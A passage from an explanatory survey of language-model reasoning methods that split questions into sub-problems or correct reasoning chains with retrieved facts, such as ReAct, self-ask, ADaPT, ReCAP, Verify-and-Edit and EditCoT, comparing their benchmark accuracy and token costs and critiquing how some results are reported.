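Fixed lists can use far fewer tokens than interleaved ones. An interleaved method typically calls the model again after every result, and the model reprocesses the instructions, the examples and everything that has happened so far. ReWOO's planner processes the examples only once. Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. ReWOO used about 2,000 tokens per question and was 42.4% accurate, while ReAct used about 9,800 and was 40.8%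 accurate.

A fixed list does not guarantee this saving. ReWOO gives each step only the earlier results it refers to, while least-to-most prompting gives each step all of them. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the most accurate method with a fixed plan used about four times as many tokens as methods that answer in one call.

That method marks which sub-problems depend on each other, so independent ones can run in parallel. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 65.2% on HotpotQA, ahead of chain of thought at 63.2% and ReAct at 53.3%. On a set of programming problems, ReAct scored highest, at 89.9%, against 84.3% for the fixed plan. Liu and colleagues suggest that interleaving suits programming because code improves through repeated revision. However, their tests did not use outside tools, which removes one of the main reasons to wait before choosing the next step.

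Fixed lists also help a model stay on the subject. Huang and colleagues point out that writing all the sub-tasks at once ties them closely to the original task, while a long interleaved process can drift away from it. Xu and colleagues found signs of this when they examined 100 wrong answers each from ReAct and ReWOO. The reasoning was misleading or off-track in 76 of ReAct's answers and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct also ran out of context space in 18 cases, and ReWOO in none.

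People can check a fixed list of sub-problems before the model starts solving them, and they can also use the list to divide up work. For *MoNaCo* (2025), a set of questions that may require dozens of documents, skilled workers wrote a decomposition for each question. One question is whether people in Midwestern US states support same-sex marriage more than people in the Deep South. Workers then only had to answer simple questions, such as which states are in the Midwest, and software combined the answers.

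Fixed decompositions work best when the structure of a task is known in advance. For software development, a person can specify the stages (design, coding, review and testing) and leave the model to carry them out. Yang and colleagues note that this saves computation, makes results less variable and lets designers add checks for known weaknesses. SCAN's structure is also known. Only eight of its words determine how a command breaks down, and they have a fixed order of precedence, like the operators in arithmetic. Eight examples were therefore enough to teach a model to split its commands.

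## Methods that choose the next sub-problem after seeing earlier answers

In interleaved methods, the model chooses each sub-problem after seeing the earlier answers. Research has moved toward such methods, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks.

ReAct is the simplest interleaved method. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it gives a final answer. It never writes a list of sub-problems, so any plan is implicit in its thoughts. Plan-and-execute instead uses a fixed plan. One model call writes the whole plan, and a separate call carries out each step.

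Four other designs make the sub-problems explicit but can still adapt to earlier answers. They differ in what triggers a new sub-problem and when they stop.

| Method | What triggers a new sub-problem | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ask | The model judges that it needs another follow-up question | The model writes a final answer instead |
| Decomposed Prompting | The previous sub-task returns an answer | The model writes an end marker |
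| ADaPT | An attempt at the task fails | The necessary steps succeed, or splitting reaches a depth limit |
| ReCAP | The first sub-task on the list ends, in success or failure | The revised list is empty, or the environment ends the run |

### Self-ask: one follow-up question at a time

Press and colleagues introduced self-ask in 2022, using a few-shot prompt whose examples label every step. *SUNAR* (2025), which presents a retrieval method, reprints examples in this format. In one, the question is whether Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins lived longer. The response first states that follow-up questions are needed. The first follow-up is how old Haecker was when he died (65), and the second is how old Watkins was (69), so the answer is Watkins.

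A model that imitates these examples writes its questions and answers in one continuous text. After each intermediate answer, it either writes another follow-up question or gives the final answer. The prompt template in *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024) includes an explicit instruction to answer directly if no follow-up question is necessary.

Because each follow-up is a complete question with a label in front, a program can intercept it, send it to a search engine and paste the result in as the intermediate answer. The original version used a GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, with Google Search, according to *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (2023). Without a search engine, the model writes the intermediate answers itself. The model needs no extra training in either case, unlike in Self-RAG,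 a related method in which the model has to learn to produce a special marker to trigger retrieval, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

One weakness is that the search runs only if the model calls it. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (2023), models with self-ask prompts used the tool only about 80% of the time.

Self-ask's early results were good. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) reprints a small comparison on text-davinci-003, another early OpenAI model. On 2WikiMultihop, self-ask matched the reference answer exactly for 37% of questions, compared with 30% for chain of thought and 28% for ReAct. On MuSiQue, another multi-hop set, the scores were 28%, 19% and 23%. Part of self-ask's lead over chain of thought probably comes from retrieval, which standard chain of thought doesn't use. ReAct also uses retrieval, so self-ask's lead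 over ReAct is better evidence that clearly stated sub-questions helped.

### Decomposed Prompting: a handler for every sub-task

In self-ask, one prompt teaches the model both how to split a question and how to answer the parts. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) separates these jobs. A decomposer prompt shows the model how to write sub-questions and name a handler for each one. A handler can be another few-shot prompt, an ordinary program such as a search engine, or a further decomposer. The controlling program sends each sub-question to its handler, adds the answer to the decomposer prompt, and has the model write the next sub-question.

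For the task of joining the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", with a space between them, the run looks like this:

| Sub-question from the decomposer | Handler | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are the words in "Jack Ryan"? | Splitting text | Jack, Ryan |
| What is the first letter of each word? | Finding a letter by position | J, R |
| Join the letters with a space | Joining text | J R |
| (end marker) | | J R |

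Finding the first letter of a word is easy, but text-davinci-002 had trouble finding letters at other positions. Khot and colleagues therefore made the letter-finding handler a decomposer too. It first has the model list each letter with its position, as in (N, 1), (a, 2), (n, 3), and then pick the letter at the right position. The least-to-most template for second-to-last letters lacked this step.

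Khot and colleagues tested Decomposed Prompting on picking the third letter of each word, which none of the letter-finding examples covered. It was close to 100% accurate on lists of up to five words. Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts did worse, even when they spelled out the same procedure. The separate prompts seem to have taught the hard sub-task better than a long combined example could. The few remaining errors came from the handlers. For "Nancy", one handler returned c instead of n from a correctly numbered list, and no later step corrected it.

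A decomposer can also call itself. To reverse a long list of words, it splits the list in half, reverses each half and joins the results with the second half first. It keeps halving until each piece is short enough to reverse with an ordinary chain of thought. This method let an older GPT-3 model reverse lists longer than those in its examples, which it could not do with a chain of thought alone.

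These letter and list tasks follow the same procedure whatever the words are, so the decomposer never needs to change course after seeing an answer. With questions about the world, the next sub-question can depend on the previous answer. For the question of what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in, the decomposer first generates the sub-question of which company made it. Only after the search handler returns Mack Rides can it generate the next one, which country Mack Rides is from. With code-davinci-002, searching once per sub-question gave better results on 2WikiMultihop and MuSiQue than searching once with the whole question. The two methods did about equally well on HotpotQA, which fits the doubts about how many of its questions need several hops.

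In one of the largest gains that Khot and colleagues report, accuracy on a sample of 300 GSM8K problems rose from 36% to 50.6% when they extracted the final number from the chain of thought with a second model call instead of a program that searched for the words "answer is". This gain had little to do with splitting questions. The reasoning prompt stayed the same, so much of the apparent reasoning failure had been a formatting problem.

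### ADaPT: split only after a failure

Self-ask and Decomposed Prompting split a question without waiting for the model to fail at it. *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) lets the model try the whole task first. An executor, which works like ReAct, attempts the task, and a planner runs only if the executor fails.

```
adapt(task, depth = 1):
    if executor(task) reports "task completed":
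        return success
    if depth == maximum_depth:
        return failure
    steps, operator = planner(task)     # usually 3 to 5 steps
    if operator is AND:                 # every step must succeed, in order
        run adapt(step, depth + 1) until one fails
    if operator is OR:                  # one success is enough
        run adapt(step, depth + 1) until one succeeds
    return the outcome
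```

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. If the executor fails, the planner writes three steps joined by AND: find a mug, clean it, and put it on the desk. If the executor then fails to find a mug, the planner splits only that step into two options joined by OR: look on the countertop or look in the cabinet. Plan-and-execute would have failed at that point. Prasad and colleagues also keep each plan short, because a long one would depend on guesses about where the mug is.

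They used GPT-3.5 for both roles and tested three text environments: a simulated household (ALFWorld), a shopping site (WebShop) and a game of crafting Minecraft items from recipes (TextCraft). The table below shows the percentage of tasks each method solved. Reflexion, one of these methods, retries the whole task after writing notes on what went wrong.

| Environment | ReAct | Plan-and-execute | Reflexion | ADaPT |
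|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 43.3 | 43.3 | 57.5 | 71.6 |
| WebShop | 32.0 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 44.0 |
| TextCraft | 19.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 52.0 |

ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion, so extra calls alone do not explain the difference. It also split harder tasks further. In TextCraft, successful runs averaged 1.9 levels of splitting for recipes with two layers of ingredients and 2.8 levels for recipes with three.

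These results come from a model now several generations old. In a later test, plain ReAct with GPT-4o solved 84% of the ALFWorld tasks, more than ADaPT did with GPT-3.5.

### One question through self-ask and ADaPT

The two methods behave differently on a question from *Plan Before Search* (2026): for which club did the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or, football's award for the best player of the year, play in 2012? Prasad and colleagues built ADaPT to act in environments, so the ADaPT column shows what it would do if its environment were a search engine.

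| Step | Self-ask | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that follow-up questions are needed | The executor searches for the answer to the whole question and reports "task failed" |
| 2 | Asks who won the 2007 Ballon d'Or: Kaká | The planner writes two steps joined by AND: find the winner, find his club in 2012 |
| 3 | Asks which club Kaká played for in 2012: Real Madrid | The executor finds the winner, Kaká, and reports "task completed" |
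| 4 | Gives the final answer, Real Madrid | The executor finds the club, Real Madrid, and reports "task completed" |

If the executor had found Real Madrid in step 1, ADaPT would have stopped without calling the planner. Self-ask avoids splitting the question only if the model decides, before trying to answer, that it needs no follow-up questions.

ADaPT is weak when the executor doesn't notice its own mistake, because the planner runs only if the executor reports failure. In *Plan Before Search*, a search agent without a plan put both halves of a question into one query. The results drifted to the 2011 and 2012 awards, and the agent wrongly settled on Lionel Messi. An ADaPT executor that made this mistake would probably report "task completed", so the planner would never run.

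Prasad and colleagues found that the executor's reports closely matched its real successes. But in their environments, the text returned after each action helps show whether the action worked. A search engine gives no such signal when it returns the wrong year's award. Prasad and colleagues suggest adding outside checks before extending the method to question answering.

*The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023) applies a similar idea directly to questions. The model answers a question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. Unless the rating is high, it writes sub-questions and answers them in the same way, up to set limits on depth and number of rounds. The method relies on reported confidence instead of reported success, so it still fails in the same way when the model gives a wrong answer a high rating.

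### ReCAP: a full list, rewritten after every step

ADaPT gives each sub-task its own prompt, so the model can lose track of the larger plan while it works on a part. *RECAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps everything in one running text. The model writes a complete list of sub-tasks, as in a fixed decomposition, but the program carries out only the first. If that sub-task is too big for a single action, the model writes a new list for it and works through that list in the same way. After each sub-task ends, the program puts the rest of the current list back into the text, and the model revises it based on what happened.

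The prompt keeps only the most recent messages, typically the last 64 exchanges. The program keeps reinserting the remaining plan, so the overall goal stays in the prompt after the early messages drop out.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in a simulated kitchen called Robotouille. Every recipe needs at least 10 actions, and some need more than 80. In one run, a lettuce was on the cutting board that the model needed for an onion. ReAct got stuck in an endless loop of stacking the onion on the lettuce and taking it off. ReCAP returned to the larger plan, moved the lettuce to an empty table and cut the onion. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

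| Task | ReCAP | ADaPT | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, each action finishes at once | 70.0 | 40.0 | 38.0 |
| Kitchen, some actions take time | 53.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| ALFWorld | 91.0 | | 84.0 |
| FEVER | 63.5 | | 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (GPT-4.1) | 44.8 | | 39.6 |

The advantage shrinks as tasks get shorter and disappears on FEVER, where checking a claim takes fewer than ten steps. The result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, is harder to interpret because ReCAP ran inside a different agent program from the ReAct baseline. The planning method may therefore not account for all of the five-point difference.

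ReCAP is also expensive. Running all 134 ALFWorld tasks cost $118.40 with ReCAP and $37.89 with ReAct, so ReCAP solved nine more tasks for about $80 more. Most of the extra cost came from the added reasoning in the prompts and the additional steps for splitting tasks.

### Does flexibility pay?

Each of these methods beat the baselines its designers chose. In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues compared the general approaches with one another, without outside tools. The table shows each method's score, with the average number of tokens per problem in parentheses. Plan-and-solve writes a plan and carries it out in a single call. The last row is the version of plan-and-execute that marks which steps depend on each other. In the writing task, the model must write a story that includes the answers to five trivia questions, and the score is the share of correct answers that appear.

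| Method | MATH | HumanEval (code) | Writing | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17.1 (240) | 83.6 (330) | 46.5 (500) | 60.3 (1,350) |
| Chain of thought | 50.1 (890) | 86.2 (720) | 49.6 (590) | 63.2 (1,470) |
| Plan-and-solve | 49.4 (970) | 84.5 (770) | 48.8 (740) | 62.1 (1,580) |
| ReAct | 44.7 (5,870) | 89.9 (3,420) | 61.5 (3,550) | 53.3 (5,180) |
| Plan-and-execute | 52.1 (10,520) | 82.5 (7,890) | 62.5 (8,630) | 63.0 (8,250) |
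| Plan-and-execute, with dependencies | 48.0 (4,330) | 84.3 (3,860) | 64.3 (3,430) | 65.2 (6,600) |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored seven points below a direct answer and used almost four times as many tokens. Its lead in writing code is also uncertain, because it scored lower than chain of thought on a separate set of open-ended coding questions graded by another model. Liu and colleagues attribute that lower score to the lack of a tool for running code.

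Plan-and-execute scored highest on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it beat chain of thought by only two points and used twelve times as many tokens. The test had 617 problems, so a two-point difference could easily come from which problems were included. On the writing task, plan-and-execute used nearly twelve times as many tokens as plan-and-solve, the single-call method that used the most.

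Plan-and-execute, which plans first, also used more tokens than ReAct on all four tasks. When the story had to include ten trivia answers instead of five, plan-and-execute used about 18,800 tokens and its score fell to 54.3, while ReAct used about 5,000 and scored 62.7.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al. (2026) ran a harsher test in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They wrote 50 planning problems, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning patients to hospital beds, and used software to check every action. In one setting, the model had to submit a complete plan. In the other, it acted step by step and could check the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the run.

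The best combination for writing complete plans, GPT-4o with a chain of thought, solved 77.5% of the solvable problems, while the best for planning step by step, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 40%. ReAct did worse than a plain request for a complete plan with all four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, and used an average of 25,600 tokens per problem instead of 1,500.

Acting step by step should not have put the agents at a disadvantage, since they could always write a full plan first and then carry it out. But they rarely used their extra freedom, checking the current state before only about 7% of their actions. Most failed runs ended with an action that was impossible at that moment.

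The rules favour planning ahead, because a real agent can often recover from a bad move. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that simply telling the step-by-step agents when an action is impossible would help them. The problems were also fully predictable, and the models were not reasoning models.

Fixed plans do much worse when the usual planning assumptions do not hold, for example when an agent cannot see everything or cannot undo an action. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026), an agent with a fixed plan had a success rate near zero under such conditions. In several easier scenes it was faster than more flexible agents, but mostly because it gave up sooner. Comparing average speed can therefore make a fixed plan look more efficient than it is.

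Recent work on stronger models gives a mixed picture:

- **Trained planners.** *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trained one planner that revises its plan during the work and another that writes it once. The revising planner did better with all three models tested, and its lead was largest on the hardest tests, including AIME.
- **Repeated attempts.** *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested a planning pattern that tries several routes and has a judge pick one. On SWE-bench with DeepSeek-V4, it solved 40.0% of the tasks. Three ordinary ReAct attempts with a judge solved 41.0%, so on this test the planning added nothing beyond the extra attempts.
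- **Cost of revision.** In simulated airline and retail tasks, *Prefix Executability* (2026) measured the cost of writing a plan, checking it and revising it before acting. Compared with ReAct, this took about 14% more tokens with GPT-5.4 and 27% more with GPT-4.1. Responses with GPT-5.4 also took 46% longer.

### Choosing a method for each question

Since no method won on every task, Liu and colleagues built Select-Then-Decompose, which chooses one for each question. It works in a loop:

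1. **Select.** The model reads the question and judges whether it calls for strict logic, repeated correction or wide exploration. It then picks one of the six methods in the table above.
2. **Execute.** The program runs that method and gets an answer.
3. **Validate.** The model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. The program accepts a score of at least 0.7. Otherwise it switches methods, up to three times, starting with a direct answer, then a random single-call method and finally a random one that makes several calls.

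On HotpotQA this approach scored 65.3 with about 1,640 tokens per question. The best single method scored practically the same but needed 6,600. On MATH it matched plan-and-execute with a quarter of the tokens. It did worse on the writing task, scoring 59.2 against 64.6 for the best fixed plan, and 55.7 against 64.1 when the story needed ten answers.

About 85% of its final answers came from methods that make a single call, so the savings came mostly from leaving questions whole when splitting them was unnecessary. Validation also seems to matter. Accuracy on HumanEval was 88.6% with the full loop and 86.0% without the confidence check, though on a test this small the difference is only a few problems. The check also shares a weakness with ADaPT's success report, since the model grades its own work.

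In mathematics tests, Liu and colleagues found that a larger solver helped more than a larger planner. They also tried reasoning models in each role. Using a reasoning model as the solver helped at all three sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. As planners, reasoning models wrote fewer unusable plans than ordinary models at the two smaller sizes but more at the largest, where they often failed to follow the required format. Liu and colleagues recommend using the strong model as the solver and a basic model as the planner.

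In ADaPT's results, a good planner can still help a weak solver a great deal. On a development set of ALFWorld games, the open model LLaMA-2-70B solved 20.4% of the tasks alone and 43.3% when GPT-3.5 planned for it. Using GPT-3.5 as the executor as well raised this to 58.3%. Unlike the mathematics experiment, which compared better and worse planners, this one compared having a planner with having none. Finding a mug in an unfamiliar house also depends more on knowing where to look, which the planner supplies.

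## Verify-and-Edit: correcting a reasoning chain with retrieved facts

ADaPT splits a task after the model reports failure, and Select-Then-Decompose switches methods after the model reports low confidence. Verify-and-Edit also acts only after a sign of uncertainty, but it keeps the reasoning steps and replaces the facts in them.

Correcting a reasoning chain with retrieved facts makes sense if wrong facts are the main problem. In the *ReAct* paper, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) examined 50 chain-of-thought answers to HotpotQA questions that had been marked wrong. They traced 56% to hallucination (made-up facts or steps) and 16% to other faulty reasoning. Most of the remaining answers were right but did not match the answer key's wording.

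### The procedure

Every question goes through a sampling stage, and the uncertain ones also go through an editing stage. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues works like this:

```
verify_and_edit(question):
    chains = sample 5 chains of thought
    answer, chain, score = the answer with the most agreement
    if score >= 3:
        return answer                      # leave it alone

    for each sentence in chain:
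        query = model(question + sentence) # write a verifying question
        evidence = search(query)
        sentence = model(evidence + query) # answer it from the evidence

    return model(question + chain)         # answer again
```

The editing stage makes two model calls per sentence. In the first, the model reads the original question and the sentence and writes a verifying question. In the second, it answers that question from the retrieved text, and its answer replaces the sentence. The second prompt leaves out the old sentence, so the model cannot copy the mistake from it.

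Zhao and colleagues tried retrieving facts with Google, a Wikipedia search and the search component of DrQA, an older question-answering system. For the last two, a small language model picked the three retrieved sentences most similar to the verifying question. The HotpotQA prompt prepares the model for misleading text. One solved example puts the true population of Rimini, 146,606, next to passages about made-up cities with the same description but different populations.

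The agreement score uses the version of self-consistency that weights each chain's vote by the chain's probability. With five chains, each adding at most 1, the score runs from 0 to 5. The threshold of 3 is a little stricter than a majority vote. For example, three agreeing chains with weights of 0.9 would score 2.7, and the program would edit their answer even though most chains agreed on it.

On HotpotQA, accuracy was highest with a threshold close to 3. At higher thresholds, the program mostly edited answers that were already correct, and the retrieved text sometimes disrupted sound reasoning.

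About 40% of cases fell below the threshold. Editing a two-sentence chain adds five generations (two questions, two new sentences and a new answer) to the five samples, so the average across all cases is seven generations per question. Zhao and colleagues estimated that editing one FEVER claim cost $0.014, compared with $0.017 for ReAct.

### The president's spouse, step by step

For the question about the president born on 4 August 1961, Zhao and colleagues give the false first sentence and the verifying question that should follow from it. The rows marked "illustrative" are invented to complete the example.

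| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Who is the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961? |
| Answers from five chains (illustrative) | Jacqueline Kennedy, Michelle Obama, Jacqueline Kennedy, Hillary Clinton, Laura Bush |
| Agreement (illustrative) | Two chains agree, so the score is at most 2 and editing begins |
| Sentence 1 | The US president born on 4 August 1961 is John Kennedy. |
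| Verifying question 1 | Who is the US president born on 4 August 1961? |
| Retrieved text (illustrative) | Barack Obama, the 44th president, was born in Honolulu on August 4, 1961. |
| New sentence 1 (illustrative) | The US president born on 4 August 1961 is Barack Obama. |
| Sentence 2 (illustrative) | John Kennedy's spouse was Jacqueline Kennedy. |
| Verifying question 2 (illustrative) | Who was John Kennedy's spouse? |
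| New sentence 2 (illustrative) | John Kennedy's spouse was Jacqueline Kennedy. |
| New answer (illustrative) | Michelle Obama |

The program searches with a question because the false sentence contains the wrong name. A search for that sentence would probably bring up pages about Kennedy, which could show that he was born in 1917 but not which president was born in 1961.

The answer to the verifying question must also provide the information needed to correct the sentence. Asking "When is John Kennedy's birthday?" would show that the sentence is false but would not give the correct name to replace his. The prompt for writing verifying questions therefore includes the original question to show what information is needed.

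Sentence 2 exposes a weakness in how the program writes verifying questions. It bases the second question on the original sentence, which still names Kennedy, so the search returns a true but useless fact. To answer "Michelle Obama", the model has to ignore that sentence and recall who Obama's wife is. That is easy for a famous couple, but the model may not have learned the answer for obscure people.

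In a run reported by Zhao and colleagues, the model was asked which show other than *Hello Ross* the comedian Chelsea Handler appeared on in January 2016. It first named *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon* and then described it. Editing changed the show named in the first sentence to *Chelsea Does*, while the second sentence remained a correct but irrelevant statement about Fallon. The model still gave the right answer, but in this case the edited first sentence already contained it.

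*Chain-of-Knowledge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from an overlapping team, corrects the sentences in order. It edits the first sentence, has the model write the next one from the corrected version, and then checks that one too. In one example, the question asks when the Argentine actor who directed *El Tio Disparate* was born. Once the first sentence names Palito Ortega instead of Fernando Birri, the next search is about the right man.

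On HotpotQA, this method answered 34.1% of questions correctly when it checked sentences in order and 31.2% when it checked them all in parallel. An automatic fact-checker rated 69.5% of the method's second sentences as accurate, up from 52.1% before editing.

### Results on a GPT-3 model

Zhao and colleagues used text-davinci-003, the strongest GPT-3 model available to them at the time, so their results are now dated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The HotpotQA questions come from a harder subset called Adversarial HotpotQA.

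| Method | Adversarial HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihop | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 23.1 | 16.9 | 46.8 |
| One chain of thought | 31.8 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Self-consistency, 5 chains | 31.2 | 27.7 | 52.0 |
| Verify-and-Edit, Wikipedia | 35.7 | 33.1 | 53.6 |
| Verify-and-Edit, DrQA | 36.0 | 31.1 | 53.3 |
| Verify-and-Edit, Google | 37.7 | 33.6 | 53.9 |
| Verify-and-Edit, dataset's own paragraphs | 56.8 | 37.2 | |

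Editing helped with every search system. With Google, it raised accuracy over self-consistency by 6.5 points on Adversarial HotpotQA, 5.9 on 2WikiMultihop and 1.9 on FEVER.

In the last row, the method chooses from the paragraphs that come with each question, which include the ones containing the answer, instead of running an open search. This shows roughly what it could do with near-perfect search. On Adversarial HotpotQA, it scored 19 points higher than with Google search, so poor search results were a major limit. On 2WikiMultihop, it scored less than 4 points higher and still got almost 63% of the answers wrong, so most of the errors there must have had some other cause.

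Verify-and-Edit had less to gain on FEVER, whose claims need fewer reasoning steps, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The threshold for editing is probably another reason. With only three possible labels, five chains can avoid a three-vote majority only by splitting 2–2–1. Li and colleagues found agreement on FEVER so high that they edited any answer with fewer than four votes.

When the model answers again from the corrected chain, it can fix more than factual errors. One question asks which brand's comic character inspired a song on a 1977 album by the band Suicide. The original chain named the Marvel character Spider-Man, and the model answered "Spider-Man" instead of naming the brand. Retrieval corrected the character to Ghost Rider, and the model then answered "Marvel Comics".

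Zhao and colleagues also had two doctoral students compare chains for 50 HotpotQA questions without telling them which method had produced each chain. The students judged the edited chain more factually accurate 53% of the time and the self-consistency chain 17% of the time, with 30% ties. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The result favours editing, but with so few questions and such low agreement, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

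Zhao and colleagues call this a study of faithfulness, but the students judged whether the facts were right. A factually accurate reasoning chain may still not reflect what determined the model's answer.

More accurate facts do not always lead to right answers either, because the model can still reason badly from them. In a similar study of 100 outputs, Li and colleagues found that people preferred the corrected chain in 44% of the cases where the final answer was still wrong. In 73% of those, they thought the better chain should have led to a better answer.

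### The 3.8x claim

Zhao and colleagues claim a "3.8x accuracy improvement" over similar methods with retrieval. That sounds as if Verify-and-Edit answered almost four times as many questions correctly. In fact, the figure is a ratio of two gains, 6.5 points for Verify-and-Edit and 1.7 for a combination of ReAct and self-consistency, which come from quite different experiments:

| | Verify-and-Edit | ReAct with self-consistency |
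|---|---|---|
| Model | text-davinci-003 | PaLM, 540 billion parameters |
| Chains sampled | 5 | 21 |
| Source of facts | Google | A simple Wikipedia tool |
| Questions | A selected, harder subset | The whole HotpotQA test |
| Self-consistency alone | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| With retrieval | 37.7% | 35.1% |

If both methods use Wikipedia, the ratio falls to about 2.6. On FEVER, the best ReAct combination gained more than Verify-and-Edit, 4.2 points against 1.9. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same model and questions.

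The choice of test questions also favours a correction method. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a set with more wrong answers gives the method more to correct. For Adversarial HotpotQA, earlier researchers ran another GPT-3 model on 1,000 questions and kept 125 that it got right and 125 that it got wrong. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for FEVER, which is why a single chain of thought scores exactly 50.0% on it. Only the 2WikiMultihop questions were a random sample.

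Li and colleagues reran Verify-and-Edit with a newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo, as a baseline for their own method, and the gains shrank. The table shows how many points Verify-and-Edit gained or lost compared with self-consistency when the prompt contained three or six solved examples.

| Test | 3 examples | 6 examples |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| FEVER | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Medical exam questions | +7.5 | +1.3 |
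| Physics questions | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| Biology questions | +0.8 | −3.3 |

Apart from one large gain on medical questions, Verify-and-Edit made little difference and sometimes made results worse. On HotpotQA with six examples, it scored 34.4%, the same as a single chain of thought. Li and colleagues had an interest in showing that their newer method was better, but the group includes the lead developers of Verify-and-Edit, who had good reason to run it properly.

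### Errors the model agrees on

Verify-and-Edit never checks an answer that the chains agree on. Zhao and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to have low agreement, but the published figures suggest that many had enough agreement to avoid being checked. On Adversarial HotpotQA, self-consistency was wrong on 68.8% of the questions. If the program edited 40% of the questions, at least 28.8% of the questions had a wrong answer that it never checked, which is more than four in ten of the errors.

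*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a model that has stored a wrong fact usually repeats it with little uncertainty, so uncertainty checks tend to miss the error. It recommends retrieval for such cases. But Verify-and-Edit retrieves facts only after the model shows uncertainty, so it skips many of the cases where retrieval is most needed.

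A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) tested questions for which a model had the right answer stored and found that many of its false answers had high certainty. *HACK* (2025) treats this failure as separate from errors caused by missing knowledge.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than answers in which the model openly expressed doubt. Some confident errors disappeared when the researchers rephrased the question without adding information. Those that persisted through every rephrasing were the hardest to correct, even with outside knowledge.

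### EditCoT: edit when the facts conflict

One alternative is to compare every chain with outside facts, however confident the model is. Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) do this with EditCoT in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*. They designed it for knowledge editing, which means making a model answer according to new facts without retraining it. In one test question, the new fact is that the baseball manager John Farrell works for FC Groningen, a football club, instead of the Boston Red Sox, and the model must name the sport associated with his employer.

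1. **Write a chain.** The model answers from memory and then writes a chain that leads to its answer.
2. **Look for a conflict.** The program uses the steps of the chain to search a store of new facts. The model then labels the retrieved fact as contradicting the chain, supporting it or irrelevant.
3. **Rewrite the chain.** If there is a contradiction, a second model, the editor, rewrites the chain to fit the new fact.
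4. **Repeat and answer.** The program returns to step 2 until it finds no more conflicts or reaches a limit. The original model then answers from the final chain.

Because the editor rewrites the whole chain, one correction can change the later steps too. After it corrects Farrell's team to FC Groningen, the next sentence is about football instead of baseball.

The editor needs training on only a few hundred examples, which the model can generate itself. The model answers HotpotQA questions once with Wikipedia text in the prompt and again without it, starting from partial versions of the first chain. Where the two chains contradict each other, the chain generated without Wikipedia becomes the text to correct, and the first chain becomes the target.

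Wang and colleagues measured how often each method would start editing on MQuAKE-CF-3k, a set of 3,000 questions that each depend on one to four changed facts. Self-consistency triggered an edit in 37% of cases and EditCoT in 95%. The dataset is especially hard for an agreement threshold because the model learned the old facts in training and its chains tend to agree on them. The same problem arises in ordinary use when a fact changes after a model's training ends.

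Every question behind the 95% figure needed an edit, so a program that always edits would score 100%. To see whether the method affected other knowledge, Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on questions unrelated to the changed facts. Accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.7% with EditCoT, and to 34.3% when they added retrieved text to the prompt instead.

Starting an edit also does not guarantee a right answer. On MQuAKE-CF-3k, the same model with EditCoT answered 35.4% of questions correctly, even though a question counted as correct if the model got any one of its three phrasings right. Another method, which builds a graph of related facts, reached 54.1%, though it did worse than EditCoT with a different model, Qwen2.5 14B.

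A further edit can undo a correct one. In the Farrell example, the first edit produced a correct chain, but the program then searched again, retrieved an irrelevant fact about a different club, AGOVV Apeldoorn, and treated it as a contradiction. The editor moved Farrell to that club and changed the sport back to baseball. Wang and colleagues found only one or two such errors in about 200 cases.

The other, more common failure was that the chain left out a necessary step. This kind of check can correct false steps but not add missing ones. In one example, the question was which country the sport of the club NK Nafta Lendava comes from, and the changed fact was that football began in Hong Kong. The model's chain gave the country where the club is located and did not mention where football began, so the search had nothing to match with the changed fact.

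### SAFE: check each step while the model writes

Both EditCoT and Verify-and-Edit wait for a complete chain, by which time an early error may have shaped everything after it. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, have a second model check each step before the first model writes the next one:

1. **Write one step.** The first model, the generator, writes a single step that states one fact from the supplied passages or draws one conclusion from earlier steps.
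2. **Check it.** The second model, the verifier, checks whether the passages and the earlier steps support it.
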